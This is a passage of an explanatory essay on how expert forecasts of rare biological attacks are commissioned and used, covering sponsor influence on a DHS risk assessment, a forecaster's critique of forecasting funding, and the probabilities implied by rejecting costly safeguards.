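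DHS told the committee that it could not easily change the scope of its assessment or the way it presented the results, because the White House had prescribed both. DHS's statement doesn't show that anyone altered a probability. But an assessment that only ranks biological agents against each other can't show whether the government is spending too much or too little on them in total.

The front matter of the National Research Council's critical review discloses that DHS paid for the review and checked it for security before publication, and that the committee then reworded a few statements that readers might misinterpret. DHS also requested the expert poll that it used to argue against the committee.

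Sponsors can influence assessments written in words as easily as numerical ones, and numbers make some kinds of influence easier to spot. If a company reports only the risk of attacks that kill 10,000 people, a critic can ask the same panel about attacks that kill 50. The best protection is to have someone outside the company write the questions, publish them before the experts answer, and promise to publish the results whatever they are.

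### Do unstated estimates guide decisions anyway?

*forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, written by a forecaster who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He sees no clear case in which forecasting led to demonstrably better decisions. He also distrusts arguments that multiply a small probability by a large number, as calculations of expected harm from rare attacks do, because he says people are very bad at estimating small percentages.

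One commenter replies that every grant already contains an unstated forecast that it will achieve something, so it would be better to state the forecast. Decisions about safeguards also contain unstated forecasts. Suppose a company rejects a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. If preventing a death is worth $8 million, the safeguard is worth its cost when the yearly chance of the epidemic is above 0.01%. The company is acting as though the chance is lower than that, but Righetti's estimate of the chance without more capable AI is 15 times that threshold.

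But the decision doesn't reveal what the company believes. Its managers may think the chance is 1% and still reject the safeguard because other people would suffer most of the harm. A stated estimate lets readers tell the two explanations apart, which is probably the strongest argument for publishing one.

The defenders also claim that only stated estimates can be checked, which is only partly true for rare attacks. Decades without an attack would hardly test a forecast of 0.1%. Outsiders can still check the definition, the arithmetic and some of the component estimates. They know that forecasters overestimated novices' success in Active Site's laboratory trial only because the forecasters had written down numbers.

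None of this proves that panels improve decisions. FRI's chief executive says its work has informed important decisions but accepts that confidentiality makes this hard to establish publicly. Another commenter objects that influencing a decision doesn't necessarily improve it. The essay's author adds that people who work in forecasting should expect to overrate its value.

Researchers could use questions with known answers to test whether forecasts improve decisions. They could give two groups of officials the same evidence about past laboratory trials, give one group a panel's forecasts as well, and ask both which safeguards they would have funded. If the forecasts didn't lead to better choices, relying on them for attacks that nobody has seen would be hard to justify.
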